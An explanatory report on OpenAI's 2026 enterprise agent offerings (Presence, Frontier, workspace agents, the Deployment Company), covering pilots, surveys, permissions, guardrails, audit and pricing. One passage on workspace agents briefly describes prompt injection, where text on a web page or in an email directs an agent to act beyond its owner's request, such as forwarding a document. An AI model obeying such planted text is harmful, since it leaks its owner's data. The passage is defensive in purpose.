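# Where OpenAI Presence fits among OpenAI's 2026 enterprise agent offerings

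## Before 2026: how companies used OpenAI's models, and why pilots stalled

OpenAI Presence is a managed product that provides AI agents for one defined job inside a large company, such as resolving billing disputes or supporting insurance claims, by voice or chat. OpenAI launched it on 22 July 2026 with *Introducing OpenAI Presence* (2026), after three other offerings to companies earlier that year. Frontier, a platform for running and governing many agents, came out on 5 February. Workspace agents, which staff build themselves inside ChatGPT or the messaging app Slack, followed on 22 April. On 11 May OpenAI launched the Deployment Company, a business it controls that places engineers inside customer organisations. Presence is the narrowest of the four because it supplies an agent for a particular job, and it includes the engineers who set that agent up.

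### What an agent needs in order to act

An agent is software built on an AI model that takes steps and uses tools to finish a task. Unlike a chatbot that explains a refund policy, an agent can issue the refund. OpenAI's *Workspace agents* (2026), a training page, similarly distinguishes one-off requests, such as drafting text, from repeatable work that runs across shared systems and needs consistent results.

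Suppose a customer phones because her bill shows the same charge twice. The model works out what she wants and picks the next step. The company's written instructions explain how to handle duplicate charges, starting with verifying the caller's identity. The agent also needs data (her account record) and tools, which are connections that let it use other systems. One tool might read the billing record and another might issue a refund. Permissions limit both data and tools, so the agent can open only this caller's account and can refund up to perhaps $50 without a person's approval.

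If the disputed sum is larger, or the caller asks for a human, the agent passes the conversation to a person, which is called a handoff or an escalation. OpenAI's help page for Presence lists much the same parts, and adds that the receiving team should get structured context with the handoff, so the caller ought not to have to start again.

Companies usually also add guardrails, which are checks that block or redirect an agent when it goes outside its set limits. Permissions control which systems the agent can use, while guardrails cover what it does with that access, such as promising compensation that company policy doesn't allow.

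Most of these parts are specific to each company. Two phone companies could use the same model, but they would have different billing systems, refund rules and staff to take the difficult calls.

### What OpenAI sold by the end of 2025

ChatGPT Enterprise and custom GPTs mostly helped people who were already working at a computer. ChatGPT Enterprise, on sale since August 2023, gave a company's staff the ChatGPT assistant with administrator controls and stronger data protection. Custom GPTs followed in November 2023. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI subscribers get new 'workspace agents' to automate complex tasks across teams* (2026) describes them as specialised versions of ChatGPT that an employee could build without code, by writing instructions and perhaps uploading a few files, and then share with colleagues.

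Companies generally used the API (application programming interface) for anything their customers would use directly. It let a company's own software send requests to OpenAI's models and get answers back. The API was self-serve, so developers could sign up and start without OpenAI's staff. It became much more useful for phone calls on 28 August 2025, when OpenAI made its Realtime API, which handles live speech, generally available and released a new voice model, gpt-realtime. Thousands of developers had already built on the Realtime API's test version. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says New Speech-to-Speech Model Designed for Customer Support*, OpenAI had trained the model with customers on tasks that included customer support, and reported that it followed complex instructions better and called tools more precisely.

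OpenAI also offered tools for building agents. Its Agents SDK, a code library released in March 2025, let programmers chain model calls and tools together, and AgentKit, released that October, added a visual editor for laying out an agent's steps. These tools saved programming time, but someone still had to connect the company's systems, such as billing, and write its policies, such as refund rules, in a form an agent could follow.

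*Now available* (Khairnar, Safari and Kazmi, 2025) announced a voice agent from PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, on 7 October 2025. PwC acted as a systems integrator, an outside company that connects and installs software for large organisations. OpenAI supplied the models and the Realtime API and collaborated on development. PwC's contact-centre team (a contact centre is the department that answers customers' calls) connected the agent to voice streaming and the major contact-centre platforms. The package also included live monitoring and a way for the agent to recover when a conversation went wrong. PwC offered its own software, agent OS, for more advanced security and for working with other agents.

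The announcement is weak evidence on whether the agent paid off, because all its figures are projections. PwC projected cost savings of up to 70% at 100,000 calls a month and up to 20% fewer escalations to people. One unnamed network and technology company expected to cut the cost of handling billing and payment calls by up to half. Still, on 15 July 2026, one week before Presence came out, PwC (2026) announced a wider customer-service offering around its voice and digital agent, with a joint centre of expertise with OpenAI. Companies could therefore still get an agent through a contractor when Presence launched.

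### From a pilot to production

A pilot is a trial, typically with few users and close supervision. In production, the agent serves real customers and changes real records, and the company is responsible for its mistakes. A small trial can also miss failures that would affect many calls in production. If an agent mishandles one call in fifty, a trial of thirty calls has a better than even chance of showing no failures, but the same agent would mishandle 2,000 of the 100,000 monthly calls in PwC's projection.

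OpenAI mostly attributed stalled pilots to problems outside the model. In *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (2026), it blamed scattered data, complex permissions and integrations that each become a one-off project, and added that teams were still learning how to run agents. Ankur Bhatt of Rippling, a software company and OpenAI customer, said in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) that the hard part was integrations, memory and user experience. Axios reported in *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told reporters most companies still lacked a simple way to use agents without reworking everything else. All of these statements come from sales material or a sales briefing, and OpenAI was selling products meant to solve these problems.

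*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a better check because it draws on people who build agents. It surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. It also includes interviews with 20 teams, 14 of which had an agent in production. Because the study sought out working systems, it cannot show how often projects fail, but it does show what teams with working systems had to do. Reliability was the biggest problem. When asked for their top priority, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

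That partly supports OpenAI's account. In five of the 20 case studies, fitting an agent to older systems and their security and compliance rules limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it. But the interviewed teams also reported that correctness failures grew as tasks became more complex, which cleaner integration alone wouldn't fix.

Testing was difficult in ways that a pilot can hide. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal test set with expected answers. One team that builds voice agents said a test made for one client is of little use for the next, because each client has its own tools and local way of talking. An insurance team learned about some mistakes only after they had led to financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. With so little formal testing, people do much of the checking. Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 74% relied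 on human evaluation, though only 31 answered, so the exact share means little.

Simulations and graders can do part of that work. A simulation tests an agent in a staged conversation before real users meet it, for example with a scripted caller who demands a refund after the refund period has ended. A grader is an automatic check of whether the agent reached the right outcome and followed policy. About half of the respondents to Pan and colleagues' survey already used an AI model to judge outputs, though every interviewed team that did so also kept human reviewers.

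Neither technique can cover everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions in advance, because agents are meant to handle situations nobody spelled out step by step. Testing long sequences thoroughly also costs more than most companies can justify. The paper concludes that people need to supervise agents while they run.

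*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a method for qualifying agents for a given workflow, recommends that before launch a company measure whether the agent and its human reviewers together reach the reliability the job requires, and what the review costs, rather than just the agent's success rate. Two agents with similar scores when working alone can need quite different amounts of review. This seems right for customer service, where an agent that reliably hands over the calls it can't handle may be worth more than one that resolves slightly more calls but answers the rest as if it could handle them.

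The surveyed teams were most cautious about permissions. Some agents had read-only access and left every change to an engineer. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Interviewed teams said they had started with employees because mistakes there did less harm and experts were close by. Only five of the 20 cases needed answers in real time. The work OpenAI chose for Presence, talking to customers live and changing their accounts, was therefore among the more difficult tasks companies were giving agents in 2025.

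Many companies also lacked full confidence in their own controls. In a Gartner survey from May and June 2025, only 13% of respondents strongly agreed that they had effective governance for the risks of agents, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

An agent that was correct at launch can also become wrong later, when the company changes its prices or refund window. Customers start asking about things that no one tested. OpenAI cited these changes as one of its reasons for Presence. Switching to a better model doesn't always improve the agent either. Pan and colleagues found that new models can break instructions and tests tuned to an old one, and that some teams kept older models running for this reason. A pilot that lasts a few weeks may end before any of these problems appear.

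Some of the stalled pilots may not have been worth finishing. Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma described most projects at the time as early experiments driven by hype and often misapplied, according to Digitalisation World's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will Be cancelled*. The forecast still has a year to run. To the extent that Verma was right, more engineers and better testing would rescue only some of the stalled pilots, and choosing the right jobs for agents would matter as much.

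### How many companies got past the pilot

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. By respondents' own account, roughly a quarter of large companies had moved past pilots in 2025, and fewer than half had by mid-2026.

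Scaling in one function may still mean limited use. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that no more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, with IT the highest. The survey relies on respondents' reports about their own employers, and "scaling" is only a rough stand-in for "in production". McKinsey also has a commercial interest as an investor in OpenAI's Deployment Company.

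Other surveys give much higher numbers, mainly because they count different things. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025 and got 75%, but that figure includes respondents who were only piloting an agent. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports deployment above 50% in June 2026. An earlier round of that survey covered 130 leaders at US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, a much smaller and more select group than McKinsey's.

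### Engineers as part of the product

Much of the work of moving a pilot into production needs people who know both the model and the customer's systems. A forward deployed engineer (FDE) works inside a customer's organisation to build and launch a system. In *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026), OpenAI says these engineers connect its models to the customer's data, tools, controls and business processes. PwC's team did similar work for its voice agent in 2025.

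It is harder to add engineers than to copy software, and this affects who can buy Presence. The product is in limited general availability, meaning OpenAI sells it for real use but only to customers it accepts. It is not self-serve. According to OpenAI's help page, access depends on whether the workflow fits, whether the customer is ready, and how much delivery capacity is free. Frontier also started with a limited set of customers in February, and OpenAI's engineers worked alongside their teams.

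## February 2026: Frontier, a platform for running many agents

OpenAI announced Frontier, the first of the year's four offerings, on 5 February 2026. It is software for managing agents, not one of the "frontier models" (the industry's term for the most capable AI models) that those agents run on.

OpenAI said companies were using agents in many places, but each agent had information about only a small part of the business. For example, a sales agent might have a customer's contract, while a support agent has only her complaints. OpenAI argued that a new agent can then add complexity instead of helping. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told reporters that she had faced much the same problem when she ran Instacart, the grocery delivery company. *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Simo's teams there spent months integrating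 each AI tool they chose, and the tools still didn't work with one another.

OpenAI modelled Frontier on how companies take on staff. The platform is supposed to give agents, which OpenAI calls "AI coworkers", what a new employee would get, including an introduction to the business, feedback on their work and access to the systems their jobs require.

### What the layers do for an agent at work

OpenAI's launch post includes one example, from a customer it doesn't name. Millions of this customer's hardware tests had failed, and its engineers spent nearly half their time searching logs, documents and code for the causes. OpenAI reported that agents cut the time to find the root cause of one failure from about four hours to a few minutes.

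Frontier's business context layer connects agents to the company's information sources, including data warehouses, ticketing tools, internal applications and the customer relationship management (CRM) system. In the hardware example, the agent pulls together simulation logs, internal documents, workflows and code.

An agent with access to a company's systems can still go wrong if two of them describe the same thing differently. Frontier addresses this with what OpenAI calls a "semantic layer", roughly a shared account of what the company's data means. *OpenAI Frontier* (Ashley, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, uses gross margin as an example. If an agent doesn't recognise that the figure in the CRM is the same measure as the one in the company's finance software, it may invent an answer or get stuck. Somebody has to establish these equivalences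 for every company, and the analysts noted that OpenAI had given little detail about how Frontier worked.

In the agent execution layer, an agent can read files, run code and use tools on the customer's own machines, in the customer's cloud or on OpenAI's servers. The hardware agent runs the whole investigation and returns the most likely cause and a suggested next step. Agents also store memories of past work, so an agent that has traced a fault once might find it faster the next time.

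Creating an agent looks fairly simple. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Frontier agent management platform and new GPT-5.3-Codex model* (2026), an employee describes the task in a chat box and then connects the applications the agent will need. The employee can also add "skills", packaged extensions for tasks with several steps.

Evaluation and optimisation tools are meant to show managers whether an agent does its job well. SiliconANGLE describes a dashboard with measures such as the number of support tickets an agent has processed and its success rate. In *Management for Agents*, the newsletter The Batch inferred from OpenAI's promotional pictures that customers can set two kinds of measure, one that compares the agent's output with known correct answers and another that uses a language model to judge qualities such as politeness.

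OpenAI reported how much time the hardware agent saved, but not how often its diagnosis matched the cause that engineers eventually confirmed. This matters a lot because a wrong diagnosis after three minutes could lead an engineer to spend longer on the problem than the original four hours.

At four hours each, the millions of failures in OpenAI's example would take millions of hours to investigate, yet OpenAI put the engineers' effort at thousands of hours a year. Either they investigated only a small fraction of the failures, or one investigation often explained many of them. In the first case, the agents' main benefit might be examining failures nobody had time for, although OpenAI claimed only the hours saved. OpenAI also said its engineers worked alongside the customer's team, so the software's contribution can't be separated from the engineers' work.

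The last part of the design covers identity, permissions and audit. Each agent has its own identity, comparable to an employee's login, with explicit permissions and guardrails. The hardware agent might be allowed to read code and logs but not change them. If ten agents shared one employee's login, the records would show only that employee's name. With separate identities and a log of every task, a company can trace a mistake to one agent and check what access it had.

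Ashley and colleagues expected this part to decide whether companies would use Frontier, because legal and compliance teams won't approve an agent whose actions they can't audit or reverse. They found little about this in OpenAI's launch material, which mentioned identity and access management but gave no information about security functions specific to agents. OpenAI's main security page also didn't yet list Frontier.

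OpenAI has since filled part of the gap. As of 19 November 2026, its product page describes a single access system for employees and agents, with monitoring and detailed logs, and lists security standards that Frontier aligns with, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001. Those standards cover how a vendor protects its service and its customers' data, so a company still has to test whether its agents behave properly within their permissions.

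### The claim to be open, and the threat to software vendors

OpenAI says Frontier can manage agents built by the customer, by OpenAI or by other vendors. Ashley and colleagues understood this to include agents running on models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*, OpenAI attributed the openness to "open standards" but at launch specified only the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking agents to tools and data.

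Simo called Frontier "a recognition that we're not going to build everything ourselves", as Goldman reported, and said that large companies would need many different partners. She also told software companies that Frontier could help them reach large customers.

Investors mostly saw Frontier as a threat to business software vendors such as Salesforce and Workday, which typically charge for each employee who uses their product. Goldman pointed out that a customer has less reason to pay for all those licences if an agent can carry out a sales process without anyone logging in to Salesforce. The vendors were also selling their own agents, such as Salesforce's Agentforce. They were betting that customers would want agents inside the software that holds their data, and a platform that works across every system makes that less likely.

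Yahoo Finance Canada's *OpenAI debuts Frontier platform for AI agents, sending software stocks lower* linked the launch to a fall in software shares. It's hard to say how much of the fall was due to Frontier, because Anthropic had released plugins for legal and marketing work the same week and investors were already nervous about AI companies moving into business software. The fall is evidence of what investors feared, but it doesn't show that any customer had dropped a vendor.

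Analysts were less impressed. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* described Frontier by itself as "yet another agent builder and control tower tool". ServiceNow, for example, already sold a product called AI Control Tower. Microsoft had released Agent 365 a few months earlier. The Batch judged that Agent 365 focused more on security and governance, while Frontier had more features for building and improving agents.

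Constellation Research thought some companies might choose Frontier to avoid depending on their existing software vendors, but it thought the big cloud providers looked more neutral than OpenAI. That seems right, because OpenAI sells models and agents that compete with the ones it invites onto the platform. In its launch post, it also promised fast access to its own models for urgent work. Customers can run a rival's agent on Frontier, but they could reasonably wonder whether it would work as well there.

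Mark Beccue, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, had another objection. He told TechTarget that OpenAI had mostly sold to consumers, while its competitors already had account managers, contracts and years of trust with large companies, and could supply databases and computing power along with their agents. But Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner saw advantages in early access to OpenAI's newest features and direct contact with the people who build its models.

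### First customers and partners

OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first companies to adopt Frontier. It said dozens of existing customers, including the bank BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile, had piloted "Frontier's approach". OpenAI promised to open the platform to more customers over the following months.

On launch day, a spokesperson told TechTarget that Frontier wasn't yet a generally available packaged product, so "adopt" meant less than it might suggest. Frontier bundled things OpenAI already sold, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, AgentKit and the Agents SDK, and engineers would have to connect them to each customer's systems, probably with a lot of custom work. Ashley and colleagues asked how OpenAI would turn this "consultingware", which depends on consultants to make it work, into a product it could sell widely.

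The launch post's most striking results also predate Frontier. A manufacturer cut production optimisation work from six weeks to one day, and an energy producer raised output by up to 5%, worth over $1 billion in extra revenue. OpenAI named neither company. According to TechTarget, OpenAI wanted the six new customers to match results like these, so they are better read as targets for Frontier than as evidence that it works.

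OpenAI also recruited six young AI companies as Frontier Partners. Abridge and Ambience make software for medical notes, Clay automates sales work and Harvey sells AI to lawyers. The other two, Sierra and Decagon, sell customer service agents, which put them in competition with OpenAI once it launched Presence in July. The partners agreed to work closely with OpenAI to learn what customers need, design products and support deployment.

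### Consultancies and Amazon join in

On 23 February OpenAI announced multi-year alliances with four consulting firms. *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* (Kahn, 2026) describes a fairly clear division of labour. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) mainly help executives decide where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini do more of the technical work of connecting Frontier to a client's data and systems. Each firm is training a dedicated team, and OpenAI's engineers work alongside them.

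The alliances partly answer Beccue's objection. According to TechInformed, Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said OpenAI had turned to consultancies because of their deep relationships with the companies it wanted to reach. But the alliances aren't exclusive. Quinn noted in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four firms had earlier made deals with OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic and Mistral. The firms also earn money by installing software from Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow, and Kahn expected those vendors to resent consultants who promote an alternative.

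OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) illustrates Frontier with a customer service agent that resolves an issue by looking up the customer's record, checking company policy and filing the update, and escalates only when necessary. Presence does much the same job, so OpenAI was describing this use of agents about five months before it had a dedicated product for it.

Amazon became Frontier's main outside sales channel on 27 February. According to OpenAI (2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS) became the only third-party cloud provider allowed to distribute Frontier, as part of a wider deal in which Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions. The two companies also agreed to build a "stateful" environment for agents, which keeps an agent's context and memory between steps. With a stateless API, the customer's software has to supply the context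 again with each request. InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud kept exclusive rights to the stateless API.

The February terms slightly complicate the claim to openness. Frontier's agents can run in a customer's existing cloud, but a company couldn't buy Frontier through Microsoft or Google.

### From HP's pilots to late 2026

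By April OpenAI had given Frontier a central place in its plans. Dresser (2026), in *The next phase of enterprise AI*, described it as the layer that would govern all of a company's agents, while employees would work in a separate "superapp". She named Oracle, State Farm and Uber as customers using Frontier to manage agents across their companies, but gave no figures for how many agents they ran or how well the agents performed. Dresser has since left her post, and OpenAI appointed Dali Rajic to it in August.

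HP has given the most detailed public account of any Frontier customer. It began testing in February, and on 28 June HP and OpenAI announced a wider rollout. Their joint statement, reported by CIO Dive, described HP as one of the first enterprises to adopt Frontier at scale. HP was one of the six "first adopters", yet it was only moving beyond pilots almost five months after the launch. This suggests that few others had got further, though the pace isn't especially slow for a company of HP's size.

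HP's results are weak evidence of what Frontier itself adds. According to OpenAI (2026), one HP engineer got through 122 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 43 projects within weeks, and a security team freed up about 82 hours a week. OpenAI credited the first result to its models and the second to ChatGPT, so HP might have achieved both without a platform for managing agents.

Frontier's role at HP is to keep track of a growing number of agents: which ones are running, what information each can use, what rules it must follow and how well it performs. Most of the other uses were still plans in June. HP wants more consistent self-service by chat and voice for customers and for the resellers and other partners that bring in more than 80% of its business. It was also exploring whether agents could use data from its computers to investigate crashes and Wi-Fi faults.

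Frontier's basic design has changed little since February. OpenAI's product page in November still shows the same layers, with security and governance around them. OpenAI still offers engineers, though they now come from the Deployment Company through the Enterprise Frontier Program. The page gives no price and no way to sign up without OpenAI's staff. OpenAI hadn't disclosed a price in February either, when Ashley and colleagues listed three possibilities: a usage charge, a licence for each agent or a platform fee. OpenAI also hasn't announced that the wider availability it promised in February has begun, so an interested company should probably still expect a sales conversation and a project with engineers.

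Frontier may have become less prominent, though the evidence is slight. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, published in September, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), listed ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API as the products that benefit from the company's research, but didn't mention Frontier. That contrasts with Dresser's account in April. But Friar was writing a broad overview of the business, and OpenAI was still promoting Frontier two months later, so the omission doesn't show that the company has abandoned it.

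OpenAI also still advertises Frontier for customer support, even though it now sells Presence. The November page lists customer support, procurement and revenue operations as processes that agents can run from start to finish, and mentions an unnamed communications company that uses AI to speed up its call centres.

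## April 2026: workspace agents that staff build in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched workspace agents on 22 April 2026 as a research preview, an early version that may still change. Unlike Frontier, they come with ChatGPT subscriptions for organisations (the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans). An employee describes a recurring job in ordinary language, ChatGPT turns the description into an agent, and colleagues can then use the agent in ChatGPT or Slack.

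### How they differ from custom GPTs

OpenAI called workspace agents "an evolution of GPTs", meaning custom GPTs. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a custom GPT has no memory of earlier conversations. It runs only when someone opens it and types a request.

Workspace agents run in the cloud on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They have their own file storage, can write and run code, and remember things from earlier runs. They can start on a schedule or when a message arrives in Slack, and they keep working after the employee logs off. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* also treated the ability to carry out long team tasks as the main advance over custom GPTs.

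Custom GPTs could already call outside software through connections their builders defined. But a person had to start every exchange, so custom GPTs were better suited to answering questions about a policy than to producing a report every Friday.

OpenAI expects agents to improve as staff correct them in conversation, because the agents can remember the corrections. A mistaken correction could presumably persist too, and affect colleagues who never saw it.

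### Building a software reviewer

One of the agents OpenAI's own teams built handles employees' requests for new software. It checks each request against the company's approved tools and policies, recommends what to do next, and files a ticket with the IT department if necessary.

Suppose an IT manager at another company wants the same thing. She opens the Agents page in ChatGPT and describes the job in a few sentences. ChatGPT drafts a plan, which she can edit before telling it to build the agent. Since late May, ChatGPT has also asked setup questions along the way.

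She then connects the tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a help article from June, lists apps such as SharePoint and Google Drive, and a company can add its own connections through the Model Context Protocol. The manager might link the IT ticketing system and the folder that holds the software policy. She can also upload the list of approved programs, and add a skill if the review has to follow a fixed procedure.

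Before publishing, she tests the agent in a preview, perhaps by requesting a design program that duplicates one the company already pays for. She reads the answer, changes the instructions and tries again. The help article describes no more formal test, so the quality of the testing depends on the requests she thinks of. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also had no formal test set, but those were mainly teams of engineers, and an office employee may be less likely to try awkward cases.

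Once she is satisfied, she can keep the agent private, share a link or publish it in the company's directory. To use it in Slack, she gives it a name there and picks a channel. It can answer every message in that channel or only those that mention it. She could also schedule a weekly summary of open requests. If a later change makes the agent worse, she can restore an earlier version.

Another program, such as an internal request form, can start the agent through an API. As of June, the API only confirmed that the run was queued, and the other program couldn't retrieve the agent's answer. The agent had to deliver its result elsewhere, such as in a ticket or a Slack message. That works for office tasks, but it rules out using the API to run a live customer chat with a workspace agent.

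OpenAI's accounting team built an agent for month-end work, where mistakes are more serious. It prepares journal entries, reconciles the balance sheet and analyses variances, which are differences between expected and actual figures. OpenAI said the agent finishes this work in minutes and produces workpapers with the inputs and control totals that a reviewer needs. This design is sensible because an accountant can trace a figure back to its source. But OpenAI didn't report how many errors reviewers found or how long the review took, and the review could easily take longer than the agent's work.

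### Approvals, accounts and logs

By default, a workspace agent must ask for approval before it changes anything in a connected app, for example by sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. The builder can relax this requirement for particular actions or, in some apps, turn it off. Builders may be tempted to do so for an agent that runs overnight, when nobody is there to approve its requests.

Builders can also restrict what an agent can do with an app. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that can send email only to addresses at one company's domain. The builder describes the restriction in words, ChatGPT generates a rule, and the builder reviews it. These rules apply to the agent's requests and don't filter the data that comes back. If a rule blocks searches for the word "confidential", an otherwise permitted search can still return an email that contains it.

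The choice of account probably matters more in everyday use. An agent can work through the account of whoever is running it and reach only what that person can, or it can use one shared connection for everybody, which is the only option in Slack. If an IT manager sets up the shared connection with her own account, colleagues in the channel may be able to see her files or act in her name through the agent. OpenAI recommends using a service account (one that belongs to no individual) with access only to what the job requires. The advice is sound, but it relies on builders understanding the risk, and the product's main attraction is that they don't need technical training.

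Administrators can reduce this risk by deciding which groups of users may run, build, or publish agents, or publish them with shared connections. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes, workspace agents were off by default for Enterprise customers at launch but on by default for Business customers. OpenAI sells the Business plan to teams of up to 200 people, many of which are less likely to have a security specialist to check the settings.

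The Compliance API gives administrators a record of each agent's configuration, updates and runs, and they can suspend an agent that misbehaves. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, events appear in the exportable logs in under 30 minutes in 99% of cases. That is fast enough for an audit or for noticing a pattern of errors, but too slow to stop a bad email from being sent, so requiring approval before the agent acts is better protection against that.

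Agents that read outside material also face the risk of prompt injection, in which a web page or email may contain text that tells the agent to do something its owner never asked for, such as forwarding a document. The software reviewer could meet such text on a vendor's website. OpenAI said built-in safeguards help agents keep to their instructions in these cases, but its announcement gave no figure for how often they work. In the help article, OpenAI also tells builders to use the approval settings for risky workflows and to prevent data leaks, which suggests it doesn't expect the safeguards to catch everything.

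None of these controls show whether an agent does its work well. The analytics for each agent count its runs and users. A software reviewer that approves the wrong programs would still look successful by those measures if it were widely used, so someone would have to check a sample of its decisions by hand.

### Rippling's sales agent

The most specific result in OpenAI's announcement comes from the software company Rippling, where a sales consultant built an agent without help from an engineering team. The agent researches potential customers, summarises recorded sales calls and posts a briefing on each deal in the team's Slack channel. Rippling's Ankur Bhatt says this work used to take sales representatives five to six hours a week and now runs automatically.

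This is a testimonial from an early tester that OpenAI chose to publish. Bhatt works in AI engineering and didn't explain how Rippling arrived at the hours. The figure is how long the work used to take, so it equals the time saved only if representatives now spend no time on it. They presumably still read the briefings and may need to correct some of them. Bhatt also didn't say whether the briefings were as accurate as the old ones or whether Rippling closed more deals.

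The testimonial better supports the smaller claim that someone outside engineering can build a useful agent. The task also suits the product, because a salesperson who knows the account can spot a bad briefing before it reaches a customer, and a briefing that arrives an hour late does little harm.

### From a free preview to metered runs

OpenAI originally planned to start charging on 6 May. On 21 May it made workspace agents generally available to Business customers and extended the free period to 6 July. Its release notes for Enterprise and Edu customers give 22 May as the date of general availability. The Teachers plan, which was part of the preview, isn't in either notice. OpenAI began charging on 6 July, as rescheduled.

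The charge depends on how many tokens a run uses. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In late November, OpenAI charged 100 credits per million input tokens, 10 per million cached input tokens, and 500 per million output tokens. A run that reads 100,000 uncached tokens and writes 10,000 would use 15 credits. OpenAI estimates that a typical run uses between 5 and 25.

Under some Enterprise contracts, customers pay in dollars instead of credits, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. These rates make one credit worth about four cents, so a typical run costs between 20 cents and a dollar. Even if Rippling's agent cost a dollar for every deal, a representative with ten deals a week would add only $10 a week to the bill. Paying people to check the agent's work is likely to cost far more than the runs.

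Prices have also fallen. The current rates for agents on GPT-5.6 are a fifth lower for input and a third lower for output than those on an earlier rate card for GPT-5.5, which listed 125 and 750 credits. But OpenAI's estimate for a typical run is still 5 to 25 credits, so customers' bills may not have fallen as much.

Business customers pay $20 a month for a standard seat on an annual plan, or $25 if they pay monthly. Premium seats, which allow more usage, cost $100 or $125. Both include some agent use, which counts toward the same limit as Codex and several other features. OpenAI said in November that a single limit would cover all of ChatGPT and Codex from December, so heavy agent use would presumably leave less for ordinary chats.

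According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, a Business user who uses up the allowance has to stop unless the company has bought extra credits. Enterprise and Edu customers on credit contracts draw on a shared pool, and by default their usage is not capped after the pool runs out. An agent on an hourly schedule could keep adding to the bill until somebody notices, so an administrator should probably set a limit before staff start scheduling runs.

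### Plugins, team tasks and the position in December

In April, OpenAI told customers that it would soon make it easy to convert custom GPTs into workspace agents. In September, it instead announced that it would retire custom GPTs and move them to plugins, which package instructions, reference files and connected apps for use in ChatGPT. On 26 October, most Enterprise customers lost the ability to create custom GPTs. OpenAI plans to retire their existing ones on 11 December, or on 11 February 2027 for customers with an approved deferral.

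This makes some sense because many custom GPTs only answer questions and don't need an agent that runs by itself. But it makes workspace agents' place in ChatGPT less certain, especially as OpenAI has since released several products that do similar work. On 9 July it released ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks that can also run on a schedule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* for 29 September introduced team tasks, which let colleagues share recurring work, run it on a schedule or trigger, and edit its instructions together. On the same day, OpenAI made a general ChatGPT assistant available to Enterprise customers in Slack and Microsoft Teams. It has also released dots, which are personal assistants that take on continuing responsibilities. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that dots were on by default for Enterprise customers.

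OpenAI now seems to put more effort into the newer products. Its Enterprise release notes from August to late October list no new features for workspace agents. Under the November rate card, workspace agents can use only GPT-5.6, while ChatGPT Work can use the newer GPT-6.2 Sol at half the price per token. In early December, more than six months after general availability, OpenAI's main product page, *Scale your team with workspace agents*, still called them a research preview.

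OpenAI hasn't announced plans to retire workspace agents, and in late November it still listed them as part of the Business plan. For an Enterprise customer starting now, team tasks are worth trying first, since they do much of what workspace agents do and let an administrator set up the connections. Team tasks aren't available on the Business plan, so smaller companies have more reason to keep building workspace agents.

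## May 2026: the Deployment Company, engineers placed inside customers

The OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, is for organisations that want outside engineers to build their AI systems, rather than having their own staff do it as with workspace agents. OpenAI launched it on 11 May 2026 as a separate business built around forward deployed engineers (FDEs). It sells engineering work rather than software, though the systems its engineers build run on OpenAI's models.

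### Ownership and money

OpenAI owns a majority of the Deployment Company and controls it. The business started with more than $4 billion in investment and 19 partner firms, led by the private equity firm TPG, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The founding partners include the Spanish bank BBVA, Goldman Sachs and SoftBank Corp., the Japanese telecoms company. Three consulting firms, Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey, also invested. OpenAI named 15 of the 19 partners in its announcement.

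OpenAI left the financial terms out of that announcement, so the terms given here come from press reports. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that investors valued the business at $10 billion before their investment. At that price, $4 billion would buy about 29% of it. In April, Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI would invest $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion later, and would hold shares with extra voting power.

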